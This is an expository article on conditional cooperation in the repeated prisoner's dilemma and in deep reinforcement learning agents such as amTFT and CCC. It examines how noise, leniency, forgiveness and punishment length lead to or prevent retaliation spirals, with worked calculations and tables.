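# Noise, forgiveness and punishment length in learning agents that reciprocate

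## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and agents built to reciprocate

A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates as long as it judges that its partner is cooperating, and otherwise stops. Game theorists have studied such agents for decades, mostly as very short computer programs. Since 2017, researchers have also built them out of neural networks, for games in which the players walk around a board or hit a ball. Both kinds of agent can punish a partner by mistake. If the partner is also a conditional cooperator, it may retaliate, and two agents that both meant to cooperate can keep punishing each other. A designer therefore has to decide how much evidence the agent should require before punishing, how often it should forgive and how long it should punish. Most of the theory on these questions comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

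### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the payoff R; if both defect, each receives P. A player who defects on a cooperator receives T (for temptation), and the cooperator is left with S (for sucker). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player earns:

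| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is better whatever the other player does, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners and confessions.

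Writers on the repeated game usually add the condition that R be at least the average of T and S. Otherwise the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With the payoffs above, taking turns yields each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

Much of the mathematics uses a simpler version with two numbers, the donation game. A player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains b, where b is greater than c. Defecting changes neither payoff. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In the encyclopedia's example, which has the same structure, Bill owns a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would like a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap. In a donation game, defecting saves a player exactly c whatever the partner does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, defecting gains 2 against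 a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the amount varies but defecting still gives the higher payoff in any single round.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

Nothing in a single round rewards cooperation. Repetition can, because a player can answer today's defection tomorrow, but it matters how the game ends. Suppose both players know that it lasts exactly a hundred rounds. In the last round there is no tomorrow, so both defect. Then nothing done in round 99 can affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the argument runs all the way back to the start. (Real people mostly do not play this way until the last few rounds.)

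Theorists avoid the problem by making the end of the game uncertain. After every round the game continues with some probability δ, so at δ = 0.9 it lasts ten rounds on average. One can also read δ as a discount factor, meaning that a point in the next round is worth δ points now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics hardly changes.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It became famous through a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980, in which programs submitted by game theorists played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament to see whether anyone could beat it, and it won again. It won both tournaments even though it can never outscore its partner in a match,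 because it sustained long runs of mutual cooperation with many different partners. Programs that defected for a small advantage lost that cooperation and scored fewer points.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It is provokable, meaning it answers a defection immediately by defecting. It is forgiving, since it returns to cooperating as soon as its partner does. It is also clear, so a partner can quickly learn that cooperating with it is worthwhile.

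A partner who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round, for a total of 30 at δ = 0.9. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. The best way to cheat is to defect once and then cooperate through the retaliation, which gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round. This lowers the total whenever δ is above two thirds, and at δ = 0.9 the total is 29.3. These calculations assume that nobody makes a mistake, and tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes.

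### A map of simple strategies

Tit-for-tat is a reactive strategy, which means it cooperates with a fixed probability p after the partner has cooperated and q after the partner has defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds a third number for the opening move, which makes little difference in a long game. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call p reciprocity and q forgiveness and treat each strategy as a point in a square.

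Always-cooperate is at the corner (1, 1) of the square, always-defect is at (0, 0), and tit-for-tat is at (1, 0). A player at (0, 1) defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. A player who chooses each move by coin toss is at the center, (½, ½). The generous versions of tit-for-tat lie along the edge between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. They always return cooperation, and they also cooperate after some share q of defections.

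The difference p − q measures how much a strategy's behaviour depends on its partner's, and it settles whether cooperating with that strategy is worthwhile. Wolfe and Plotkin show this for the donation game. Suppose player 1 cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds, over the long run. A reactive player 2 then cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)x of them, where p and q are player 2's probabilities. Player 1 receives b for each of player 2's cooperative moves and pays c for each of its own, so its average payoff is

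bq + [b(p − q) − c]x.

Cooperating more (raising x) increases a player's payoff exactly when the bracket is positive, that is, when p − q exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. Against a partner at (0.9, 0.3), each additional cooperative move gives up 1 and brings back 1.8 on average. Against always-cooperate, it gives up 1 and brings back nothing, because that partner would have cooperated anyway. A selfish player will therefore defect on an unconditional cooperator as readily as on an unconditional defector.

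Some well-known strategies can't be represented in the square because they depend on more than the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on its own last move. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

### When cooperation is a long sequence of moves

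In the games that interest builders of learning agents, no move is labelled "cooperate". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give the example of a board game in which players move up, down, left or right. Whether a step left is cooperative depends on what is there, who wants it and where the player goes next.

Such a setting is called a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, such as a position of pieces on a board. Both players choose an action and receive a reward, and the state and the two actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A value function takes a state and a pair of policies and returns the total reward, discounted for delay, that a player can expect from that state onwards if both players follow those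 policies. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, and training adjusts the network by trial and error so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In self-play, the learner trains with another learner of the same kind, so that both improve together.

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the two players' rewards. A social dilemma is then a game in which no pair of cooperative policies is stable, because if one player commits to cooperating, the other can earn more by doing something else. This definition of cooperation is natural for symmetric games but less so when the players gain unequally, since people care about how a total is divided. Lerer and Peysakhovich accept that such games may need a different target. They also assume that any cooperative policy works with any other. If there are several incompatible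 ways to cooperate, two agents trying to cooperate also face a coordination problem, which the method does not solve.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, learners trained by ordinary self-play did not discover reciprocity unaided, even in the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner saw both players' last moves, every game started as if both had just cooperated, and the game had a 5% chance of stopping after each round. The learners could have played tit-for-tat, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

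The agent combines two policies, each trained by self-play with a different reward. In the selfish run, each player receives its own reward, which produces the defecting policy. In the cooperative run, each player receives the sum of both rewards, which produces the cooperative policy. The cooperative run is easier to get right because it amounts to a single learner controlling both players to maximize their total reward.

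Neither policy is much use by itself, so the designer writes a rule for switching between them, which makes the agent a conditional cooperator. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and records how its partner behaves. If the record looks bad enough, the agent switches to the defecting policy, and later it switches back. The agent also needs this record if the game shows it only the current board, because it cannot then see who took what twenty steps ago and so cannot reward or punish its partner's earlier behavior.

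One of the two main designs is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich first circulated in 2017. An amTFT agent compares each of its partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made, and adds up what the partner stands to gain from the difference. Once the total passes a limit, the agent plays the defecting policy for long enough to make the partner lose more than that gain, then returns to cooperating.

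Peysakhovich and Lerer also proposed the other design, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), later that year in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017). A CCC agent ignores its partner's moves and considers only the rewards it has collected. It plays the cooperative policy while its total reward is above a threshold calculated from simulated games, and the defecting policy while the total is below it.

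### The test games

Coins is played on a five-by-five grid (eight-by-eight in the CCC experiments). Each player has a colour, and coins of either colour appear at random positions. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin has the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. Players therefore get the highest joint total by leaving each other's coins alone. Training games lasted 500 steps on average. Selfishly trained agents learned to pick up every coin, while cooperatively trained ones learned to collect only their own colour.

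The Pong Player's Dilemma changes the scoring of the Atari game Pong, a video version of table tennis, so that a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. The best joint result is therefore for neither player to score. The agents see only the pixels on the screen. Agents trained selfishly tried to win every point, while those trained to cooperate hit the ball gently back and forth.

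Peysakhovich and Lerer designed Fishery so that the players cannot watch each other. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and each sees only its own half. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. Catching a young fish earns 1 point, and catching a mature one earns 3. An agent that lets a young fish go gives up 1 point so that its partner can get 3, which makes Fishery nearly a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3.

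### Three scores

Lerer and Peysakhovich compare agents across these games using three scores. Here, u(X, Y) is the average total reward of an agent of type X playing against one of type Y, C is the cooperative policy, and D is the defecting one.

- SelfMatch is u(X, X), what the agent earns with a copy of itself.
- Safety is u(X, D) − u(D, D): how the agent fares against a defector, compared with how a defector would have fared. A strongly negative number means that defectors can exploit it.
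- IncentC is u(C, X) − u(D, X), the advantage to the partner of cooperating with X over defecting on it. It should be positive.

The scores are easier to interpret alongside those for a game simple enough to work out by hand, so the second column below gives them for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and no discounting. The other columns give Lerer and Peysakhovich's results. Each cell lists SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC in that order.

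| Strategy | Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Coins | Pong Player's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate / cooperative policy | 30, −10, −20 | 68, −58, −41 | −1, −18, −14 |
| Always defect / defecting policy | 10, 0, −10 | 2, 0, −58 | −7, 0, −19 |
| Tit-for-tat / amTFT | 30, −1, 16 | 63, −16, 33 | −2, −1, 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 30, −1, 16 | 2, 0, −59 | −7, 0, −18 |

In Coins, amTFT follows the pattern expected of tit-for-tat in theory. It earns nearly as much with itself as two pure cooperators do, loses a moderate amount to defectors, and its partner earns 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. The Pong figures are less reliable. The same paper's full table of match results gives amTFT −11 against a defector, while two defectors get −7 each, which implies a Safety of about −4 rather than the reported −1. When Peysakhovich and Lerer ran amTFT again with the same trained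 policies, they got −5.2 for Safety and 2.6 for IncentC. CCC, which needs much less computation to run, did about as well in that comparison, with −4.6 and 3.3.

IncentC is also limited because it tests the agent against only one kind of cheat, the ready-made defecting policy, and a partner that could learn might find a subtler one. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins by training a new selfish learner against a fixed opponent. The learner came to exploit the cooperative policy, as expected, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both sides ended up with higher payoffs. They tried to repeat the test in Pong, but the training was too unstable.

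Grim trigger is indistinguishable from a defector in Coins, even though in theory it scores exactly the same as tit-for-tat. Two copies of it begin with the cooperative policy but earn only 2 points each, while two amTFT agents earn 63 each. This version of Grim trigger counts any move that its own cooperative policy would not have chosen as a defection. There are often several equally good routes to a coin, so a partner can set off permanent punishment just by taking a different one.

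## How a mistaken defection arises and sets off retaliation

A cooperative player can look like a defector in several ways, such as by taking an unexpected route to a coin. Some of these occur even in the plain prisoner's dilemma, while others require random rewards or a neural network that estimates the value of a move. How the players can respond to a mistake depends largely on who knows about it. A player who knows it defected by accident can accept the punishment, and a partner who can see that it was an accident can choose not to punish it. If neither knows, each player has only its own record of events, which shows the other defecting first.

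### Who knows about the mistake

An execution error happens when a player means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. Models of the repeated game usually flip each intended move with a small fixed probability ε. Game theorists call this a trembling hand, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a study of deep reinforcement learning agents, adds noise this way. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* suggests a more everyday cause, which is that a player lacks the resources to do what it intended. The player who erred can recognize the mistake by comparing its action with its intention. Its partner sees a real defection, suffers a real loss, and cannot tell from one move whether the player meant it. Trained agents can also err without added noise, because they draw each action at random from their policy's probabilities and so occasionally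 make a move that the policy makes unlikely for good reason.

In a perception error, a player acts as intended but the partner observes or classifies the action wrongly. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a player who miscounts her own payoff and so mistakes her partner's cooperation for defection. Her partner has no reason to suspect a mistake, so when she retaliates, the retaliation looks like an unprovoked defection.

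A player's fair choice can still lead to a bad result. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) studied this experimentally in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*. One person divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. On the selfish die, four faces gave the roller all the money, one split it evenly and one gave everything to the other person. Of the other two dice, one was most likely to produce an even split and the other a generous one. The other person could then raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9 at no cost. Since both people understood the dice, the choice of die showed what the roller wanted.

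Recipients cared more about the split than about the die. Getting nothing lowered their response by an average of $4.29 compared with an even split, while the choice of the selfish die lowered it by $1.47. Of the 30 recipients, 11 responded to the outcome alone, 14 to both outcome and choice, and none to the choice alone. The other five gave the full $9 reward whatever happened. Part of the effect of getting nothing is probably a dislike of ending up with less, since it still lowered the response by $2.17 when the roller had to use a die with equal chances of all three splits. The rest, about half, appeared only when the roller had some control. Punishment was free, took effect in one game in ten and could not be answered by the roller, so the experiment shows how people judge accidents but not whether a feud would follow.

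Peysakhovich and Lerer retell this two-dice experiment as the random Dictator Game to explain how their CCC agent differs from amTFT. A CCC agent reacts to an unfair split whichever die the partner chose, because it responds only to its own rewards, whereas an amTFT agent would respond to the choice of die. *To Punish or to Leave*, a follow-up to the dice experiment, gives a reason to judge partners by their choice of die, which is that intentions are presumably a better guide to future behaviour than accidental results are. A conditional cooperator has to take future behaviour into account, but it can use the partner's choice only if it can see it, which it can't in Fishery.

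The amTFT agent has a different difficulty because it must estimate how much its partner gained from a move. It simulates the rest of the game many times from the partner's actual move and many times from the move the cooperative policy would have made, then takes the difference between the partner's average rewards. With a limited number of simulations, the averages differ partly by chance. A neural network can supply the estimate with less computation, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found it hard to train one accurately enough. In Coins, cooperative agents never pick up each other's coins, so a network trained on their games learns little about how much a player gains by doing so. They had to add a round of training in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random play. The resulting network could sustain cooperation, though less efficiently than simulation did.

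Small errors matter because the agent adds up its estimates. An overestimate of 0.01 points a step comes to 5 points over a game of 500 steps. Estimates that are right on average are safer, but the sum of their random errors still tends to move further from zero as the game goes on, and it can pass the limit at which the agent punishes. Neither player knows when this happens, because the partner did nothing unusual and the agent has no better estimate to check its own against.

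Finally, an agent can mistake cooperation for defection when its partner cooperates in a different way. Two training runs rarely produce identical policies, and Peysakhovich and Lerer list this among the reasons why a CCC agent's rewards vary even when its partner is cooperating. The partner has no information that its moves look unusual. An amTFT agent handles this better than Grim trigger because the estimated gain from an equally good move averages zero.

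| Source of the mistake | What the player who moved knows | What the partner knows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | That its action was an accident | Only that a defection occurred | Prisoner's dilemma and deep RL games |
| Perception error | That it cooperated | Nothing of the mistake | Prisoner's dilemma and deep RL games |
| Chance in outcomes | That its choice was fair | The truth, if it can see the choice | Games with random rewards or transitions |
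| Error in a learned or simulated value | Nothing of the mistake | Nothing of the mistake | Deep RL conditional cooperators |
| Different cooperative policy | That it is cooperating | Only that the moves are unexpected | Games with several ways to cooperate |

The standard prisoner's dilemma has fixed payoffs and labelled moves, so only execution and perception errors can arise. Almost all the theory of noisy cooperation is about these two kinds of error.

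### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects by mistake in round 3. The table also includes a mistake by Ben in round 7.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both cooperate as intended |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | Ann defects by mistake |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | Ben punishes Ann |
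| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | Ann punishes Ben's punishment |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | Ben punishes Ann again |
| 7 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Ben defects by mistake |
| 8 onwards | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Each copies the other's defection |

After Ann's mistake, the players take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2020) describes the same repeated cycle of cooperation and defection. Nothing in tit-for-tat ends the cycle. After Ben's mistake in round 7, both players defect in every round and earn 1 each time.

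A mistake in round 7 could also have restored cooperation. It was Ann's turn to defect, and if she had cooperated by accident, both players would have cooperated from that round on. While the players alternate, the next error is as likely to restore cooperation as to cause mutual defection. If both players are defecting, one accidental act of cooperation returns them to alternation.

A perception error would produce almost the same table. If Ann had misread Ben's cooperation in round 2, she would have defected on purpose in round 3, and the later rounds would be unchanged. With an execution error, Ann could know that she defected first, but she still punishes Ben in round 5 because tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's last move.

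### Why cooperation falls to one half

The long-run result follows from watching a single move travel between the players. Ben copies Ann's first move in round 2, Ann copies Ben's copy in round 3, and so on. It is like a one-word message, "cooperate" or "defect", that the players pass back and forth. Each time, the message flips with probability ε. If it reads "cooperate" with probability x in one round, then in the next round the probability is

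(1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

When x is one half, this formula returns one half again. From any other starting value, the distance to one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε every round. Both players mean to cooperate at the start, so the probability that a given player cooperates in round n is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

For any small ε above zero, this approaches one half as the game goes on.

Ben's first move starts a separate message, and the two messages never affect each other. In any round, Ann's move belongs to one message and Ben's to the other, so their moves are independent. Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the two kinds of one-sided defection therefore each have a long-run probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. In a donation game it is (b − c)/2, half the payoff from steady cooperation.

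You, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time*, use a general method for strategies that depend only on the previous round, and it gives the same answer. They write down the probability of each of the four outcomes given the previous one, then find the frequencies that stay the same from round to round. For two tit-for-tat players, mutual cooperation follows mutual cooperation with probability (1 − ε)², follows either one-sided outcome with probability ε(1 − ε), and follows mutual defection with probability ε². These four probabilities add up to 1, as do the four for reaching any other outcome, so if all four outcomes are equally frequent, they remain so. You and colleagues also point out that with any ε above zero the starting state stops mattering in the long run, so two tit-for-tat players who begin by cooperating end up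 no better off than two who begin by defecting.

So the long-run payoff jumps. It is 3 if errors never happen and 2.25 if they happen once in a million moves. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that arbitrarily little noise is enough to damage tit-for-tat badly, and proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy. A lower error rate only postpones the damage, as the formula for round n makes clear:

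| Error rate ε | Cooperation in round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 57% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% | 50% |

Dividing the error rate by ten makes the decline take about ten times as long. This is because errors move a pair playing tit-for-tat out of mutual cooperation as often as out of mutual defection, so rarer errors slow both changes equally.

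Mistaken defections reduce cooperation more in longer games. With an error rate of 1% and a game that lasts ten rounds on average, about 92% of moves are cooperative. If the game lasts 500 rounds on average, the figure is 54%. Axelrod's tournaments had no errors, so the problem did not appear in them.

Noise seems to cause a sudden loss of cooperation's advantage only when strategies combine strictness with short memory, as tit-for-tat does. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) examines populations in which strategies compete and more successful ones spread. Among deterministic strategies that react only to the partner's last move, repetition strongly favours cooperation if nobody errs, but gives it no advantage once any error is possible. Deterministic strategies that also consider their own last move still benefit from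 repetition when errors are rare, and probabilistic strategies lose the benefit gradually.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that human players also cooperate less after incidents of noise when their partner follows strict tit-for-tat.

### When each punishment lasts several steps

Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection, so retaliation continues at a constant level. An agent that calculates its punishments can make retaliation shrink or grow. An invented model illustrates the difference simply, though nobody has tested it on real agents.

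Suppose one agent punishes its partner by mistake, and the partner treats a share m of that punishment as a new offence. The partner then retaliates with severity α, so that its reprisal is α times as large as the offence it has registered. The original punisher judges the reprisal in the same way and answers it. Each reprisal is then αm times the size of the one before, and the sizes run

1, αm, (αm)², (αm)³, …

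Each reprisal is αm times the last. If αm is below 1, the reprisals fade, and their total is 1/(1 − αm) times the first punishment. With α = 1.5 and m = 0.5, each reprisal is three quarters of the last and the total is four times the first punishment. With the same α and m = 0.8, each reprisal is 1.2 times the last, and the tenth is about six times the size of the original mistake. Reprisals start to grow once m passes two thirds at α = 1.5, or one half at α = 2, so an agent that punishes more severely needs a partner that is better at recognising deserved punishment.

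An amTFT agent is bad at recognising when its partner is punishing it. It stores only two numbers, the running total of its partner's debits and the number of steps left in its own punishment of the partner, so it doesn't track how long the partner's punishment will last. When the partner switches to the defecting policy as a punishment, the agent compares those moves with the cooperative policy as usual and records the partner's gains as debits.

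Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that amTFT gives its partner a reason to cooperate, but their theorem assumes the partner knows everything, including when the amTFT agent is punishing and when it has stopped. Such a partner plays the defecting policy during the punishment and returns to cooperation when it ends. A second amTFT agent lacks the information to do this. The theorem also guarantees lasting cooperation only for agents that start out cooperating in a game without noise.

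The published rule is simple enough to follow by hand in the prisoner's dilemma. Take two amTFT agents with α = 1.5 and a limit on debits low enough for a single defection to exceed it. A defection against a cooperator gains 2 points, so the punishment must cost the defector more than 3. Mutual defection costs each player 2 points a step compared with mutual cooperation, and two steps are therefore enough. Now let agent A wrongly conclude that agent B has defected:

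| Step | Agent A | Agent B | What the agents record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | B records a gain of 2 for A |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | Nothing, since both are punishing |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | A records a gain of 2 for B |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | B records a gain of 2 for A |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | Nothing, since both are punishing |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | A records a gain of 2 for B |

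Step 4 repeats step 1, and the cycle continues until another error breaks it. Each agent earns an average of 2 points a step. If both agents punished for k steps, the average would be (k + 4)/(k + 1), which is 2.5 when k is 1, as with tit-for-tat, and about 1.27 when k is 10. In this idealised case, a single false alarm lowers the average more the longer the agents punish.

Rounding sustains this retaliation, which should fade under the simple model. Each punishment is meant to make the partner lose 4 points, and the partner registers 2 of them, so m is 0.5. The proper reprisal would take away 3 points, or one and a half steps of mutual defection. The agent can't punish for half a step, so it rounds up to two steps, and the reprisal returns to its earlier size. Rounding should have less effect in a board game, where a punishment may last many steps and each step matters little.

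A longer punishment or a higher limit can stop the cycle of retaliation early. An amTFT agent records no debits while it is punishing, so it does not respond to retaliation that ends before its own punishment does. If A had punished for three steps in the example, B's two-step retaliation would have fallen within them, and both agents would have cooperated from step 4. With a limit of 5, B would have cooperated through A's two-step punishment, though the 4 points would have stayed on B's record and been added to any later debits.

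### What learning agents have done in practice

No one appears to have directly measured retaliation spirals between amTFT agents. Lerer and Peysakhovich report average scores, which do not show how often two agents punish each other or how long the punishment lasts. The scores do show how much two amTFT agents lose when they play each other. In Coins, they lose 8% of the possible benefit, measured as the difference between what two pure cooperators earn and what two defectors earn.

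The loss is larger in Pong. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's comparison, two amTFT agents scored −1.6 each, two cooperators 0 and two defectors −5.9, a loss of 27%. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a risky version, in which a player who concedes a point has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points instead of always losing 2. The average penalty is the same, so amTFT should in principle behave as before, but two amTFT agents scored −3.6, against −0.7 for cooperators and −5.8 for defectors, a loss of 57%.

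False alarms are a plausible explanation. Peysakhovich and Lerer remark that amTFT needs large batches of simulations in the risky game because the rewards vary so much, and too few simulations would give poor estimates of the partner's gain. Two CCC agents, which switch between the same kind of trained policies, scored 0 in the ordinary game and −0.2 in the risky one. The policies can evidently sustain cooperation, so the fault probably lies in amTFT's rule for switching between them. But many short, separate punishments would lower the average just as a few long feuds would, and the scores don't show which happened.

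The closest thing to a measurement of a retaliation spiral comes from the plain prisoner's dilemma. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built agents that try to infer whether a partner's defection was an accident. The agents use active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions that bring good results or reduce its uncertainty. Each agent knew the true error rate and learned during the game how its partner tended to react. Mahadew and Shock had pairs of these agents play 5,000-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and repeated each match 30 times.

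Both players cooperated in 80% of rounds when the error rate was 5%, in 60% when it was 10%, and in only 25% when it was 15%. If both had always intended to cooperate, errors alone would have reduced these figures to about 90%, 81% and 72%. At the 15% error rate, the agents cooperated no more often than two tit-for-tat players, who eventually both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, even though the agents were designed to allow for accidents.

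Mahadew and Shock trace the collapse to the agents' beliefs. An accidental defection leaves both agents' intentions unchanged, but if enough accidents occur close together, one agent concludes that its partner is probably hostile and defects on purpose. The partner correctly infers that this defection was deliberate and retaliates. Each agent also learns to expect more defection in future, which makes it quicker to retaliate. According to their analysis, the agents remained good at telling accidents from hostility over five rounds, even at the error rate where cooperation collapsed, but by then much of the hostility was real. An amTFT agent does not revise its beliefs about its partner, so its feuds would come instead from errors in its record of its partner's behavior.

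Mahadew and Shock argue that the collapse requires two agents that infer each other's intentions, because they saw no sudden drop when one of their agents played against tit-for-tat. The contrast looks weaker in their shorter tuning matches of 1,000 rounds. At an error rate of 15%, mutual cooperation in those matches was 37% between two of the agents and 38% between an agent and tit-for-tat.

The tuning matches give clearer evidence about how often an agent should update its model of its partner. At an error rate of 5%, agents that planned five rounds ahead and updated their models every 5 rounds both cooperated only 16% of the time. When they updated every 50 rounds, both cooperated 82% of the time. Frequent updates let a short run of accidents change an agent's expectations before it had seen enough ordinary cooperation to outweigh them.

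## Deciding that a partner has defected

A conditional cooperator needs a rule for deciding when its partner's behaviour counts as defection. Leniency is how much evidence of defection an agent tolerates before it punishes. It differs from forgiveness, which is readiness to cooperate after the agent has registered a defection. A lenient agent rarely punishes an honest partner by mistake, but a dishonest partner can take more from it before being punished.

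To see the size of the trade-off in the plain prisoner's dilemma, suppose each move has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the player intended, and an agent punishes once it has seen a certain number of defections in ten rounds. An honest partner always intends to cooperate. A cheating partner intends to defect in a random 30% of rounds, so 34% of its moves are defections.

| Defections needed for punishment | Agent punishes the honest partner | Agent misses the cheating partner |
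|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 28% |
| 4 | 1% | 54% |

Changing the number of defections that triggers punishment makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, but watching for more rounds can reduce both. If the agent watches for 50 rounds and punishes after 11 defections, it punishes the honest partner about 1% of the time and misses the cheat about 2% of the time. However, this gives the cheat 50 rounds in which to profit.

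The proportion of cheats also matters. If one partner in twenty cheats, about two thirds of the punishments under the three-defection rule fall on honest partners, because there are so many more of them.

### Adding up the partner's gains

An amTFT agent uses the debit, the partner's simulated gain from departing from the cooperative policy, as evidence of defection. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the agent runs simulations only when the partner's move differs from the recommended one. After the first move of each simulation, both players follow their cooperative policies for a fixed number of steps.

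Suppose the partner in Coins steps onto a coin of the agent's colour. If the partner averages 3.4 points in the copies that begin with this step and 2.5 in those that begin with the recommended move, the debit is 0.9.

The agent punishes when its running total of debits passes a fixed limit, which determines how lenient it is. It resets the total to zero when it starts punishing. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a higher limit leaves more room for errors in the estimates but weakens the partner's reason to cooperate. A partner that knew the limit could gain almost that much without being punished, but only once, because the total never shrinks by itself.

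For the same reason, the agent never discards an estimation error. A partner may cooperate throughout but often pick an equally good move that the agent's own policy would not have chosen. The true debit for each such move is zero, so the estimate is only random error. The sum of n random errors is typically √n times as large as one of them. If the limit is ten times the typical error of one estimate, the total is therefore typically as far from zero as the limit after 100 such moves. With this limit, half of all games produce a false alarm within about 220 such moves.

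A biased estimate makes this much worse, because a repeated error adds up in proportion to n instead of √n. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm, with the limit and the bias measured in units of the typical random error.

| Harmless unexpected moves | Limit 10, no bias | Limit 10, bias 0.1 | Limit 20, no bias | Limit 20, bias 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 11% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
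| 100 | 32% | 67% | 5% | 23% |
| 220 | 50% | 91% | 18% | 68% |
| 500 | 65% | 99% | 37% | 96% |

These figures use the standard formula for a random walk, which treats the total as changing smoothly. The real total moves in jumps, so it takes slightly longer to pass the limit, about 245 moves instead of 220.

Without bias, doubling the limit makes the wait for a false alarm four times as long. Halving the random error has the same effect without giving a partner more room to cheat, but it takes four times as many simulations. More simulations don't reduce a neural network's bias, so Lerer and Peysakhovich's warning that a learned value model needs very low bias is well founded.

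Errors can also hide a real defection. The published rule adds both positive and negative debits to the total and sets no lower bound. A run of underestimates can therefore leave the total far below zero, and the partner can then defect several times before the agent reacts. A designer could stop the total from falling below zero, but errors would then push it over the limit sooner. By the same formula, half of all games with a limit of 10 would produce a false alarm within about 76 harmless moves instead of 220.

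### What the Coins matches reveal about false alarms

The SelfMatch scores for Coins come from matches between agents of the same type, but Lerer and Peysakhovich's full table also lists matches between different types. The matches against a pure cooperator are the most useful here, because a pure cooperator never means to defect and never retaliates, so any punishment it receives is a false alarm.

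| Match in Coins | First player's points | Second player's points | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| amTFT and cooperator | 69 | 65 | 134 |
| amTFT and amTFT | 63 | 63 | 126 |
| Grim trigger and cooperator | 109 | −56 | 53 |
| Defector and cooperator | 109 | −56 | 53 |

Grim trigger, which has no leniency, treats a pure cooperator exactly as a defector would. The cooperator loses only 3 points out of 68 when its partner is an amTFT agent.

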